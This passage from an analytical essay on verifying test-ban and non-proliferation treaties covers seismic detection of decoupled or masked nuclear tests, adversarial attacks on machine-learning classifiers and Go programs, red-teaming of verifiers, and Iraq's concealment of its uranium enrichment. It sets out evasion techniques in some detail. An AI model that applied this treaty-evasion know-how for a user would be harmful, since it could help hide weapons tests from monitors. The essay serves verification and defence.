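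Records on much smaller explosions are more useful. A fully decoupled 1-kiloton test looks roughly like a tamped 15-tonne explosion to a distant station, and people set off chemical explosions of that size for ordinary reasons. The National Research Council relies on this resemblance. It judges that the International Monitoring System (IMS), the test-ban treaty's worldwide sensor network, can detect a 15-tonne explosion at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. It also cites the seismologists Kim and Richards, who reported detecting chemical explosions of only one or two tonnes from about 300 kilometres away, in the part of China just north of North Korea.

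These natural cases still bear on the designed violation because the cavity experiments, Cowboy and Sterling, showed what a muffled bomb looks like. Without those experiments, nobody would have known whether to compare a muffled bomb with an explosion of 3 tonnes or of 15.

### The evader's forecasts failed too

A state planning a decoupled test has to predict how well the decoupling will hide the explosion, and it has even fewer past cases to learn from than the verifier does.

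Azgir is the clearest example. Two sets of researchers adjusted their computer models until they reproduced Sterling's factor of 72, then applied the models to Azgir and got factors of 50 to 65. A planner who trusted those models would have expected seismic waves like those of a tamped explosion of 120 to 200 tonnes, but the actual waves matched one of about 640 tonnes.

| Explosions | Calculated factor | Measured factor | Overestimate |
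|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy, 1959 | up to 300 | about 70 | about 4 times |
| Sterling, 1966 | about 125 | about 72 | 1.7 times |
| Azgir, 1976 | 50 to 65 | 12 to 15 | 3 to 5 times |

The trouble seems to be that rock around a cavity behaves differently from rock tested in the laboratory. Heusinkveld could reproduce the ground motion recorded near Salmon only by assuming that the salt was a quarter as strong as laboratory samples. To get fairly good agreement with Cowboy and Sterling as well, he had to halve the strength again near the cavity walls. The National Research Council also suspects that salt around a real cavity differs from laboratory samples. Goldstein and Glenn, who worked on one of the models, wrote in the subtitle of a 1993 paper that simulation is easy and prediction is difficult.

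All three calculations overestimated the muffling. If that bias persists, it favours the verifier, because an evader who relies on the model will produce a stronger signal than planned. Three cases are too few to count on this, though, and researchers improve their models as they learn from past errors.

An evader who knows this history can allow for it by testing a smaller bomb, but would then learn less about the weapon it wants. The National Research Council concludes that an evader relying on the Sterling test and computer calculations would have to be very conservative about the decoupling factor or give up the method.

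### Why 500 tonnes times 70 does not make 35 kilotons

A common argument against relying on seismic monitoring rests on a simple multiplication. Suppose a network reliably detects tamped explosions of 500 tonnes or more. If a cavity makes the waves 70 times smaller, a state could apparently hide a bomb of 500 × 70 = 35,000 tonnes (35 kilotons), more than twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The multiplication applies a factor measured at 0.38 kilotons to an explosion 92 times as powerful. The volume needed for full decoupling grows in proportion to the yield, so the state would need a cavity about 92 times the volume that was enough for Sterling. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the largest air-filled cavity anyone could reasonably create and keep stable would fully decouple about 10 kilotons. Above that, the state would have to overload its cavity, and the factor would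 fall as it did in the Cowboy cavity and at Azgir. With Azgir's factor of 12 to 15, the state could hide at most 7.5 kilotons from this network, which has a 500-tonne threshold and would have detected the Azgir test.

The correction rules out 35 kilotons but leaves a serious gap. If a state could fully decouple a 10-kiloton explosion, the network would miss it because its waves would look like those of a tamped explosion of about 140 tonnes. Closing the gap requires a lower detection threshold.

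The National Research Council calls it "doubly false" that a 70-kiloton test could pass for a 1-kiloton one and so escape the IMS, since nobody can fully decouple 70 kilotons and the IMS would easily detect 1 kiloton. Where the detection threshold is 15 tonnes, multiplying by 70 gives a limit of about 1 kiloton for a hidden test. That estimate is much safer than the 35-kiloton one, because it extends the Sterling result to a bomb less than three times as powerful as Sterling.

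### High frequencies and nearer stations

The factor of 70 holds only for low-frequency vibrations. An explosion sends out waves of many frequencies. Those below the *corner frequency* are about equally strong, and above it the waves weaken quickly as frequency rises. A tamped explosion pushes a large body of rock past its elastic limit and has a low corner frequency, while a decoupled explosion of the same yield has a higher one.

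The National Research Council reproduces a calculation for 10 kilotons in which the corner frequency is 2 hertz (cycles per second) for the tamped explosion and 12.5 hertz for the decoupled one. Between those frequencies, the tamped explosion's waves weaken as frequency rises while the decoupled explosion's waves do not, so the decoupling factor falls from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 hertz.

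For a smaller bomb, the drop comes at higher frequencies. For 1 kiloton, the National Research Council gives a factor of 30 at about 15 hertz and 10 at about 25 hertz. The Office of Technology Assessment, using the Salmon and Sterling recordings, gives a lower factor of about 7 at 20 hertz, but warns that the Salmon instruments could not provide reliable data above that frequency.

High-frequency waves fade over long distances, so a network needs nearby stations to record them. The Office of Technology Assessment was impressed by recordings of very high frequencies made 200 to 650 kilometres from three chemical explosions in the Soviet Union, each of 10 to 20 tonnes.

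Nearer stations also pick up fainter events at any frequency. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a network outside the Soviet Union could detect events there down to about magnitude 3.5, and that one with stations inside could reach 2.0 to 2.5. A fully decoupled 1-kiloton test at Azgir would have a magnitude of 2.4, so the outside network would miss it but the inside network would have a reasonable chance of detecting it.

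After detecting an event, the verifier must still recognise it as a nuclear test. Decoupling may make it easier to rule out an earthquake. A muffled bomb breaks little rock and releases little of the strain already stored in the ground, so the Office of Technology Assessment expected its signal to look clearly like an explosion. At low magnitudes, it is harder to distinguish a nuclear test from the many chemical explosions in mines.

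### The dispute over 1 to 10 kilotons

The National Research Council concludes that tests of 1 to 10 kilotons with decoupling factors of 50 to 100 are "not credible" for the countries that concern the United States, and that existing monitoring would probably detect them. Other specialists took the threat more seriously.

Turnbull, in papers of 1995 and 2002, argued that states could use large cavities for tests well above 1 kiloton. He also claimed that the Soviet Union had already tested evasively in mines, on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 and in Ukraine in 1979. The National Research Council replies that seismologists know about both explosions because stations recorded them. Forty-seven stations recorded the 1972 explosion, and its magnitude of 4.6 is what a tamped explosion of its yield would produce. The 1979 explosion produced waves about a third as large as expected, which the National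 Research Council attributes to soft rock. The two cases are therefore weak evidence that the Soviet Union had mastered decoupling, although they can't show how many tests went unrecorded.

In 1991, Stevens and colleagues calculated large decoupling factors even for explosions much too powerful for their cavities, and their calculations suggested that the cavities need not be spherical. If the first result were right, a state could get most of the benefit of decoupling from a cavity that was far too small. But the National Research Council points out that neither Azgir nor Cowboy supports that result. Murphy, whose own model also gave too high a factor for Azgir, acknowledged that the calculations do not fit overloaded cavities.

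Leith (2001), in *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing*, still relied on the results of Stevens and colleagues when he wrote that substantial partial decoupling might be possible at 5 to 15 kilotons. He regarded 1 to 10 kilotons as the range of greatest uncertainty. He thought a state would need a lot of expertise and money to hide such a test, but he did not dismiss the possibility. He estimated that whether the IMS would detect one depended on where it took place. He also noted that stations had detected a 100-tonne calibration explosion in July 2000, but analysts' standard methods had classed it as an earthquake.

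This disagreement is partly due to when people were writing. Leith used estimates of the network's ability from 1996 and 2000. By 2012 sensitive stations had spread across much of Asia, and the National Research Council gave them considerable weight.

The National Research Council has the better argument on partial decoupling, because the only large test contradicts the models that Leith depended on. It has less evidence for its verdict on full decoupling, because nobody has measured a fully decoupled nuclear explosion above 0.38 kilotons. Its claim that a factor of 70 is out of reach at, say, 3 kilotons is therefore a judgement about engineering and about how much risk a government would accept. The verdict also covers only "countries of concern", most of which have little or no testing experience. The United States and Russia are the only countries known to have carried out decoupled tests.

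There is even less evidence from hard rock. Leith knew of no country that had tried to fully decouple a nuclear explosion in it. Small chemical explosions in hard rock have given decoupling factors of about 20 to 40. The National Research Council suggests that a cautious monitor should assume 40, while a cautious evader would plan on only 10 to 20. Because the data are so poor, the monitor can end up worrying about a larger test than the evader would risk.

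The two sides disagree less about tests below 1 kiloton. Leith thought a careful state could hide such a test in most countries, and the National Research Council's judgment of "not credible" applies only to tests of 1 kiloton or more.

### Many things have to go right

An evader that got the decoupling factor it hoped for could still be caught in other ways. The National Research Council lists many questions that such a state would have to answer. In outline, the state needs suitable rock, a cavity it can dig unnoticed, walls that will not collapse, a way to keep radioactive gas in, a signal below the detection threshold, the silence of everyone involved, and a bomb that doesn't explode with more force than planned.

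If the state had a 90 per cent chance of managing each of these seven things, and the chances were independent, it would have a 48 per cent chance of managing all of them. Its real chance of escaping detection could be higher, because a competent and secretive government is likely to do well on most of them at once, and because failing at one does not always lead to detection. But developing a weapon may take several tests. Each test gives the verifier another opportunity to detect the violation, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that repeated events at one place would look suspicious.

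Decoupling reduces the seismic signal but can make radioactive gas harder to contain. Because a decoupled explosion does not melt the surrounding rock as a tamped one does, the National Research Council considers leaks of radioactive gas from hard rock far more likely. After Mill Yard, clearing the air from the tunnel released 5.9 curies of radioactive material into the atmosphere. Seismic stations would not detect a leak, but the IMS also has sensors that sample the air for radioactive gases.

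An evader can also combine disguises. One old suggestion is to set off a bomb during an earthquake. The Office of Technology Assessment was more worried about a decoupled test carried out at the same moment as a large mining blast, because the state could blame the blast for any signal that escaped the cavity. It proposed that a treaty require notice of large blasts and allow inspectors to attend some of them. Such rules would keep the state from passing off a test's signal as that of an ordinary mining blast.

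Estimates of how large an explosion a state could hide depend heavily on whether the assumptions favor the evader or the monitoring network. The Office of Technology Assessment showed that cautious assumptions about seismology and generous ones about the evader imply that a state could hide 10 or even 20 kilotons from a network with stations on its own territory. With the assumptions reversed, the same network could monitor fully decoupled explosions of a fraction of a kiloton. Most experts the office consulted settled on a threshold of about 5 kilotons, provided the treaty had strict supporting rules. They were assessing the seismology of 1988, and the network has improved a great deal since.

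### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced that it had set off chemical explosives that day in a tunnel at its Nevada site to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, particularly decoupled ones. NNSA mentioned the decoupled test that Washington accuses China of conducting in June 2020. Beijing called the accusation "entirely unfounded", according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

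Researchers measured ground motion, low-frequency sound in the air, electromagnetic signals and escaping gas, including radioactive tracers placed with the explosives. They will use the data to check their models and refine detection algorithms. The announcement did not give the size of the charge or the decoupling factor.

The experiment appears to belong to a series that *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) described. The plan was for three explosions in the same tunnel, each with 13,580 kilograms of the same explosive. The first, in October 2023, was tamped. The second, planned for 2026, was to be fully decoupled, so the September explosion was probably that one. The third, planned for 2027, is to be partially decoupled, in a chamber with about a twentieth of the volume of the second chamber.

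This design avoids the main weakness of Mill Yard, where the two explosions differed in power and location as well as in their cavities. In Nevada the charge and the type of rock stay the same, so any large difference in the signals should come from the chamber. One question for Myers and colleagues is whether their models can predict the differences. In the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024), Myers says the only way to be confident that simulations are correct is to compare them with detailed measurements. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, expressed more confidence, saying "You cannot evade American innovation."

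The 2023 explosion was equivalent to 16.3 tonnes of TNT, while the specialists disagree about bombs of 1 to 10 kilotons, which are roughly 60 to 600 times as powerful. Chemical explosives also release their energy differently from a nuclear bomb, as the Cowboy researchers learned. The partially decoupled explosion will be a harder test of the models, because models that fitted Sterling gave a decoupling factor several times too high at Azgir.

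## Automated detectors tested on past cases and on designed ones

A seismic network records far more events than its analysts can study, so software has to do the first sorting. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) puts the yearly number of earthquakes at somewhat more than 7,000 for magnitude 4 or above and about 60,000 for magnitude 3 or above. Seismologists have tested some of this software on archives of past events and some on signals that they made hard to find.

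### Sorting explosions from earthquakes

*Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere* (Hoggard, Scealy and Delbridge, 2024) describes a classifier that labels an event as an explosion or an earthquake. Its input is the event's *moment tensor*, six numbers that describe how the ground deformed at the source. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Dividing the six numbers by their overall size leaves only the pattern of movement, so large and small explosions of the same kind look alike. Each event then becomes a point on the surface of a sphere with more dimensions than a globe.

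Explosions cluster in one region of this surface and earthquakes in another. Hoggard and colleagues found that the clusters are elongated, so they fitted elliptical shapes instead of the round ones used in earlier methods. A round patch wide enough to cover a long cluster also covers space where the other kind of event may lie. For each new event, the classifier compares how likely each cluster is to produce a point in that position.

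On catalogues from the western United States, the detector correctly labelled 99 per cent of explosions and 98 per cent of earthquakes. It mislabelled two of the 140 explosions: Crowdie, a nuclear test of May 1983, and DAG-1, a chemical explosion in a deep borehole in July 2018. It also recognised all of North Korea's nuclear tests from 2006 to 2017, including some that earlier methods had misclassified, according to the geophysics magazine Eos.

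Two misses in 140 is a good record, but it is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 4.5 per cent. If the classifier mislabelled 2 per cent of all earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above, it would raise about 140 false alarms a year. Hoggard and colleagues intend it for use alongside other methods.

The labels are another weak point. Vipul Silwal, an earth scientist outside the project, told Eos that the data set depends on the catalogue's earthquake labels being correct. If a hidden test were labelled as an earthquake, a detector that missed it would be scored as correct, as with any undiscovered violation.

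Nobody designed those 140 explosions to fool a classifier published in 2024. The method also needs a recording clear enough to yield a moment tensor, and a state that muffles or drowns out its explosion may leave no such recording.

### A small explosion inside an earthquake

Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025), in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*, tested whether software would detect such an explosion at all. They used a *correlator*, which searches incoming data for a match to the recording of a known explosion. A correlator can find very weak signals, as long as they come from a similar source in nearly the same place.

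Very few recordings contain both an explosion and an earthquake, so the researchers made their own. They scaled down recordings of explosions in Nevada to imitate smaller ones and added them to real data from NVAR, a group of seismometers in the same state. Simulating the explosions from scratch would have involved "too many unknowns", Carmichael explained in the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025).

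A correlator detected a shallowly buried 1.7-ton explosion 97 per cent of the time in ordinary background noise, but only 37 per cent of the time when its signal overlapped with signals from earthquakes. The earthquakes occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of the explosion.

The informative comparison is between 97 and 37 per cent, because the explosion and the type of detector stayed the same while the background changed. Hoggard's 99 per cent is not directly comparable with Carmichael's 37, because Hoggard's figure is the share of recorded explosions that one program labelled correctly, while Carmichael's is the share of inserted explosions that a different program detected.

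The seismologist Paul Richards objected in 2026 that an earthquake and an explosion seldom coincide by chance. Carmichael and his co-authors replied that they had estimated the conditional probability of a miss given that the two coincide. They agreed that the joint probability of a coincidence and a miss appears to be small.

Suppose a region has ten suitable earthquakes a day and each one can hide an explosion for 200 seconds. An explosion at a random time would have about a 2 per cent chance of falling into one of these windows, so the correlator's average detection rate would drop only from 97 to about 96 per cent. A state could reduce the detection rate for its own explosion to 37 per cent by waiting for one of these earthquakes before firing.

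### How useful is an earthquake that nobody can schedule?

In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences thought that a state trying to hide a test explosion in an earthquake's signal would have to prepare the test, wait months or longer for a suitable earthquake, and then recognise it and fire within minutes. Ten years later the National Research Council expected that the wait would typically last years and judged the scheme unlikely to succeed. Analysts can separate the explosion's signal from the earthquake's by frequency and by the direction each comes from, and can use data from the stations nearest the suspected explosion.

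Both bodies had large earthquakes in mind. A small earthquake can hide a very small explosion, and small earthquakes are far more common. Carmichael noted that newer instruments have revealed more small earthquakes around North Korea's test site than seismologists had realised. A state could also wait for a swarm or a run of aftershocks, when many earthquakes come close together.

Even so, masking looks like a poor plan on its own. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025), it works only if the explosion is too small for more than one array of seismometers to detect and no radioactive material leaks out. A second array would receive the waves from the earthquake and the explosion at different times and might record the explosion clearly.

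A 37 per cent chance of detection is also higher than a careful evader would accept. The main text of the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) assumes that an evader would plan for 10 per cent at most. *Seismological evasion*, an older American study of hiding a test in an earthquake, uses the same limit for detection by three or more stations. If the outcomes are independent, a state facing a 37 per cent chance of detection each time would have a 63 per cent chance of hiding one explosion but only a 25 per cent chance of hiding three in a row. To reduce the chance of detection to 10 per cent, it would need a stronger earthquake or an explosion smaller than 1.7 tons.

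Combining masking with a cavity would help the evading state. With full decoupling by a factor of 70, an explosion of roughly 120 tons produces low-frequency waves like those of a tamped 1.7-ton explosion. But the factor is lower at the high frequencies that nearby stations record, and the two methods suit different places. Salt is the easiest rock in which to make a large cavity, but earthquakes are very rare in most areas of thick salt, as the National Research Council points out, though Iran is an exception.

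A state can schedule a mining blast, though. Mines usually fire small charges in rapid sequence, which spreads the signal over time, so a single large explosion among them stands out. The National Research Council cites a 1993 study by Smith in which an explosion had to stay below about 10 per cent of the blast's total explosive to remain hidden. It estimates from the largest routine blasts in its records that a state could hide an explosion of 20 to 60 tons this way without decoupling.

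The masking result is evidence against trusting a correlator's 97 per cent figure, but it concerns explosions of a few tons, or perhaps about a hundred tons in a good cavity. It does little to support fears of a hidden test of several kilotons.

### Why an accurate classifier can be easy to fool

A seismologist can see that the correlator failed because the earthquake's waves covered the explosion's. Programs that learn from labelled examples can also fail on inputs that look normal to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny, often invisible changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. In Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a classifier labelled a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence.

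Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny changes add up. A very simple classifier might multiply each of *n* pixel values by a weight of size *w*, positive or negative, and add up the results. If somebody shifts every pixel by a small amount *ε* in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically changes by about *εw*√*n*. If they instead match each direction to the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the total changes by *εwn*, which is about √*n* times as much.

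A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the ratio is about 390. A tester could add random noise to thousands of pictures and see almost no errors, but still not know what a chosen alteration of the same size would do. Real image classifiers are more complicated than this sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought they behave enough like it for the argument to hold.

High accuracy can depend on the features that make a classifier vulnerable. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers use faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the label. In one experiment, they altered each picture so that an existing classifier would give it a chosen wrong label, then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. To a person, nearly every label in the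 training set looked wrong. The new classifier still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the faint patterns must have carried real information about the labels.

Those patterns also appear in the test pictures, which come from the same source as the training pictures, so they raise the test score. An attacker can change them without changing what the picture shows. They are like the books in Hardt and colleagues' school example, which stop predicting well once people have a reason to buy them.

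### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Computer scientists have proposed many defences, and other computer scientists have repeatedly broken them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. An attacker usually finds a harmful alteration by following the *gradient*, which shows how the classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless or misleading, which blocked the usual way of finding the classifier's errors but did not remove them. Athalye and colleagues replaced the gradients with approximations and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

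After that, most researchers knew that a defence needs testing with an *adaptive attack*, one built after studying that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to do this, and circumvented all of them. They chose these defences as instructive examples, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences fail, but it does show that a researcher can know about adaptive attacks, test with them, pass peer review and still be wrong about whether a defence works.

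Standard sets of attacks made careless testing less common, but a defence can pass them and still be vulnerable. In 2024 a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which combined several views of the same picture at different resolutions, held up against strong existing attacks. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) then designed attacks specifically for it in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* and cut its accuracy under attack from 62 to 4 per cent on one common set of small pictures. Its earlier track record came from standard attacks, none of which had been designed for this defence.

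The most dependable method, training a classifier on altered pictures, has made some lasting progress. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74 per cent accuracy against a strong standard set of attacks. The best classifiers get nearly 100 per cent on the same pictures unaltered. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because some alterations change a picture so much that people get it wrong too. The paper estimates that human accuracy would also level off at about 90 per cent. The 74 per cent applies only when the attacker changes each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, and a state evading a treaty does not have to keep to that limit.

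### Attacks on physical objects

A state trying to hide something from a satellite can change what the camera sees, but it usually cannot edit the inspectors' pictures. Changing what the camera sees is harder than editing a picture because the disguise has to work from different angles and in different light. Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of disguise in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They designed printed patterns, placed them on or near cars and photographed the cars from above. The patterns made the detector considerably worse at finding the cars, although lighting, weather and distance affected how well they worked.

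More recently, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on the systems in commercially sold cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did much worse than earlier laboratory results had suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attacker has to fool the camera for longer than a single frame.

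An arms control verifier is also a whole system, in which a satellite passes over a site repeatedly and an analyst may look at the pictures afterwards. An attack's high success rate against one program alone therefore overstates the danger to the verifier. But the attacks on the cars were designed for other systems, and an attacker with time to study one car's system might have done better.

This idea came up in seismology long before anyone trained an image classifier. Analysts once told explosions from earthquakes by comparing waves at two periods, about 1 second and about 20 seconds. Around 1970, someone proposed firing a series of explosions so that the waves at those two periods would look like an earthquake's. According to the National Research Council, this method does not work against modern data, which cover a broad range of periods. An evader would now have to match many measurements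 instead of two, using explosions that all push rock outwards.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go offers an unusually clear test because nobody can dispute who won. KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

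The opponent, which human amateurs could beat, won by drawing KataGo into positions that the program misjudged. In the most effective kind, KataGo's stones formed a large ring around a group of the opponent's, and KataGo did not recognise that the ring was in danger until too late to save it. The same trick worked against other leading programs, and a strong human player learned to use it without a computer's help.

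KataGo had learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself, with both sides trying to win, so its record was much better than one built on natural cases. The record was still a poor guide to how KataGo would do against an opponent that had studied it, because skilled players had no particular reason to steer the game into those strange rings.

KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different neural network design. Some protected against known attacks, but none generalised well enough to withstand newly trained opponents, most of which won with further variants of the ring trick.

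The attackers could play against a copy of their victim as often as they liked and see the result of each game. An evader without a copy of the verifier lacks this advantage. A later section covers how much having a copy or the source code improves an attacker's chances.

### Building the record from attempts to evade

A good defense of track records is that they can include attempted evasions. If skilled people try hard to fool a verifier and fail, a state learns much more from their failures than from a thousand ordinary earthquakes. Carmichael's inserted explosions are a step in this direction, because they let the researchers test thousands of awkward cases with little effort and without waiting for a real one.

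The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied are the main reason for caution, because each already had such a record. In most cases the inventors had run the attacks themselves. Inventors tend to test the weakness their defence was meant to fix, and they have little reason to keep going once their attacks stop working. Tramèr and colleagues found no single method that would have broken all thirteen. Someone had to be willing to work out why each defence seemed to succeed and then design an attack to fit it.

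So the attackers should be independent of the builder. For a treaty verifier, an obvious choice is the state that would rely on it, since that state suffers if the verifier misses a violation. But most treaties bind both sides, so a state that finds a flaw may hide it for its own use instead of reporting it. Private testers from several countries would be less tempted to do this, though a government could still hire or pressure them.

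A reward for success also helps, as long as it is worth more than keeping the secret. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) designed a contest along these lines in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders submit a program that tells birds from bicycles, and attackers may try to fool it with any picture that a person would find unambiguous. The program may decline to judge difficult pictures, but it must make no confident mistakes. This rule suits a verifier better than an average accuracy score does, because an evader may need only one dependable way to cheat.

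Testers would have to start again after each important change, because retraining a classifier, moving a sensor or altering a threshold can close one gap and open another. An attack that failed against the old version may work on the new one. Repeating the old attacks is not enough. A tester who had rerun only those against the improved Go programs would have wrongly declared some of them safe.

Expert attackers are expensive, so automation would make repeated testing more practical. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues measured whether AI agents could break published image defences by themselves. One agent broke 75 per cent of the simplified, textbook-style defences but only 13 per cent of those in researchers' actual code. Human experts had broken many defences of the same kind, so an automated attacker's failure is weak evidence that a defence is sound. That may change,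 as later agents may well do much better.

The rule of three assumes independent trials, so it does not apply to 300 failed attacks that are variations on one bad idea. It would be more useful to publish how much time, money and knowledge the attackers had, and how much of each their easiest success took. Testers could also plant known flaws in a copy of the verifier and see how many the attackers find. If a team finds nothing in the real system, that result is more reassuring when the team found nine of ten planted flaws than when it found two. However, this test covers only the kinds of flaw that the testers thought to plant.

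The artificial cases also have to be realistic. Carmichael's method treats a small explosion as a scaled-down copy of a larger one. But a decoupled explosion has a different mix of frequencies, so a correlator that looks for tamped explosions might detect decoupled ones less reliably than the inserted signals suggest. Checking this requires real explosions in cavities, such as those in the Nevada tunnel series.

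## How Iraq adapted its concealment to inspectors and satellites

Unlike the researchers who broke those detectors, Iraq's government had a treaty to violate. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let the IAEA inspect its reactors, but it secretly worked on a bomb through the 1980s while the inspections went on. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to open almost any building to inspectors. They learned a lot about how Iraq had hidden its weapons programmes and how it was still hiding things from them.

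### What the IAEA saw before 1991

IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, writes that the reactors, fuel laboratory and store they checked took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, explain that nobody looked at the rest because routine inspections covered only the nuclear material that a state had declared. The IAEA could demand a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and no government had asked for one in Iraq.

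In 1982 Iraq began secretly exploring ways to enrich uranium at Tuwaitha itself. The inspectors' judgements about the declared material were nearly all correct, so an accuracy record for the IAEA in Iraq would have looked excellent for most of the decade. Not every judgement was correct, because from 1988 Iraq also cheated at a declared reactor, making about 3 grams of plutonium with a fuel bundle meant only for display. In the inspectorate example's terms, Iraq had mostly abandoned route A, diverting declared material, for route B, the secret plant.

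*Deception Activities*, a compilation by the Federation of American Scientists, says that the physicist Jaffar Dhia Jaffar reportedly persuaded Saddam Hussein in 1981 that Iraq could stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and build weapons in secret without serious difficulty. Jaffar, who went on to lead the nuclear weapons programme, was right for almost ten years. Davis and Kay estimate that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost between 5 and 10 billion dollars.

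### Separating uranium with magnets

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to about 90 per cent for a weapon.

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic isotope separation, or EMIS. A machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them as a beam through a strong magnetic field, which bends the beam into a circle. If all the atoms have the same energy, the radius of the circle grows with the square root of their mass, so the radii for uranium-238 and uranium-235 differ by a factor of √(238/235), or about 1.0064. Iraq's larger production machines used a radius of 1.2 metres, so after half a turn the two isotopes landed about 15 millimetres apart, far enough for separate pockets to catch them.

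In practice the ion beams spread out and overlap, so Iraq planned to enrich uranium in two stages. Seventy large machines would raise the share of uranium-235 to 18 per cent, and 20 smaller ones would raise it to 93 per cent. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) puts the planned output of the first plant at 13 to 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

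American engineers had used machines of this kind, called calutrons, to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States later switched to another method and declassified much of the design.

### A plant with no fence

Iraq put its first production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Its magnets needed a great deal of electricity, and the main building drew on 132 transformers of one megawatt each. A photo-interpreter looking for an important secret factory would expect power lines, fences and air defences. Iraq buried the power line, which Albright says was to hide how much electricity the plant used. It built no fence, because the plant lay inside a large military zone that kept people away. Iraq also filtered the exhaust air three times to remove traces of uranium.

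Iraq also hid the purpose of the Tarmiya plant from its builders and suppliers. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *EMIS Procurement* describes how a Yugoslav state company designed and built the plant believing it would make heavy military equipment. The company's engineers drew the plans in an Iraqi office and could not take them away. They could not re-enter a building after handing it over, so they never saw the machines.

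An export official checking Iraq's orders against a control list would have found nothing to object to. European foundries cast the magnet cores in rough form, and Iraqi factories finished them. The plant needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies, and an order of that size might have raised suspicion. Iraq bought about 40 for the larger machines, in small lots from seven companies, and its engineers copied several of the imported models. It also settled for graphite one grade below the kind that required an export permit.

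The disguise partly worked. By the time of the Gulf War, analysts had noticed Tarmiya but thought it might be a missile factory or a plant for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that are a more modern way to enrich uranium. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Iraq had disguised the plant's everyday appearance, but this emergency response showed that the site mattered, and heavy bombing followed.

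Iraq told the first IAEA team, in May 1991, that Tarmiya made transformers. Thorne writes that the inspectors noticed the huge electrical load and the rows of identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fitted that story. Manhattan Project veterans then studied the team's photographs, and the plant's purpose became much clearer.

Iraq was better at hiding Tarmiya than at running it. Only eight of the 70 large machines were working when the war began, and Albright calculates that in their best month they produced at about 5 per cent of the planned rate. These production problems might have been temporary. According to War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

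### Did Iraq choose its method to fool satellites?

During Iraq's war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, the United States gave Baghdad satellite pictures of the fighting. Tucker, who had worked as an inspector in Iraq, argues in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) that Iraqi officials learned from this how sharp the pictures were, what the satellites covered and how analysts read the results. He writes that the officials also knew photo-interpreters would look for plants like the American and Soviet ones, so Iraq turned to a method from the 1940s that almost none of the interpreters would recognise.

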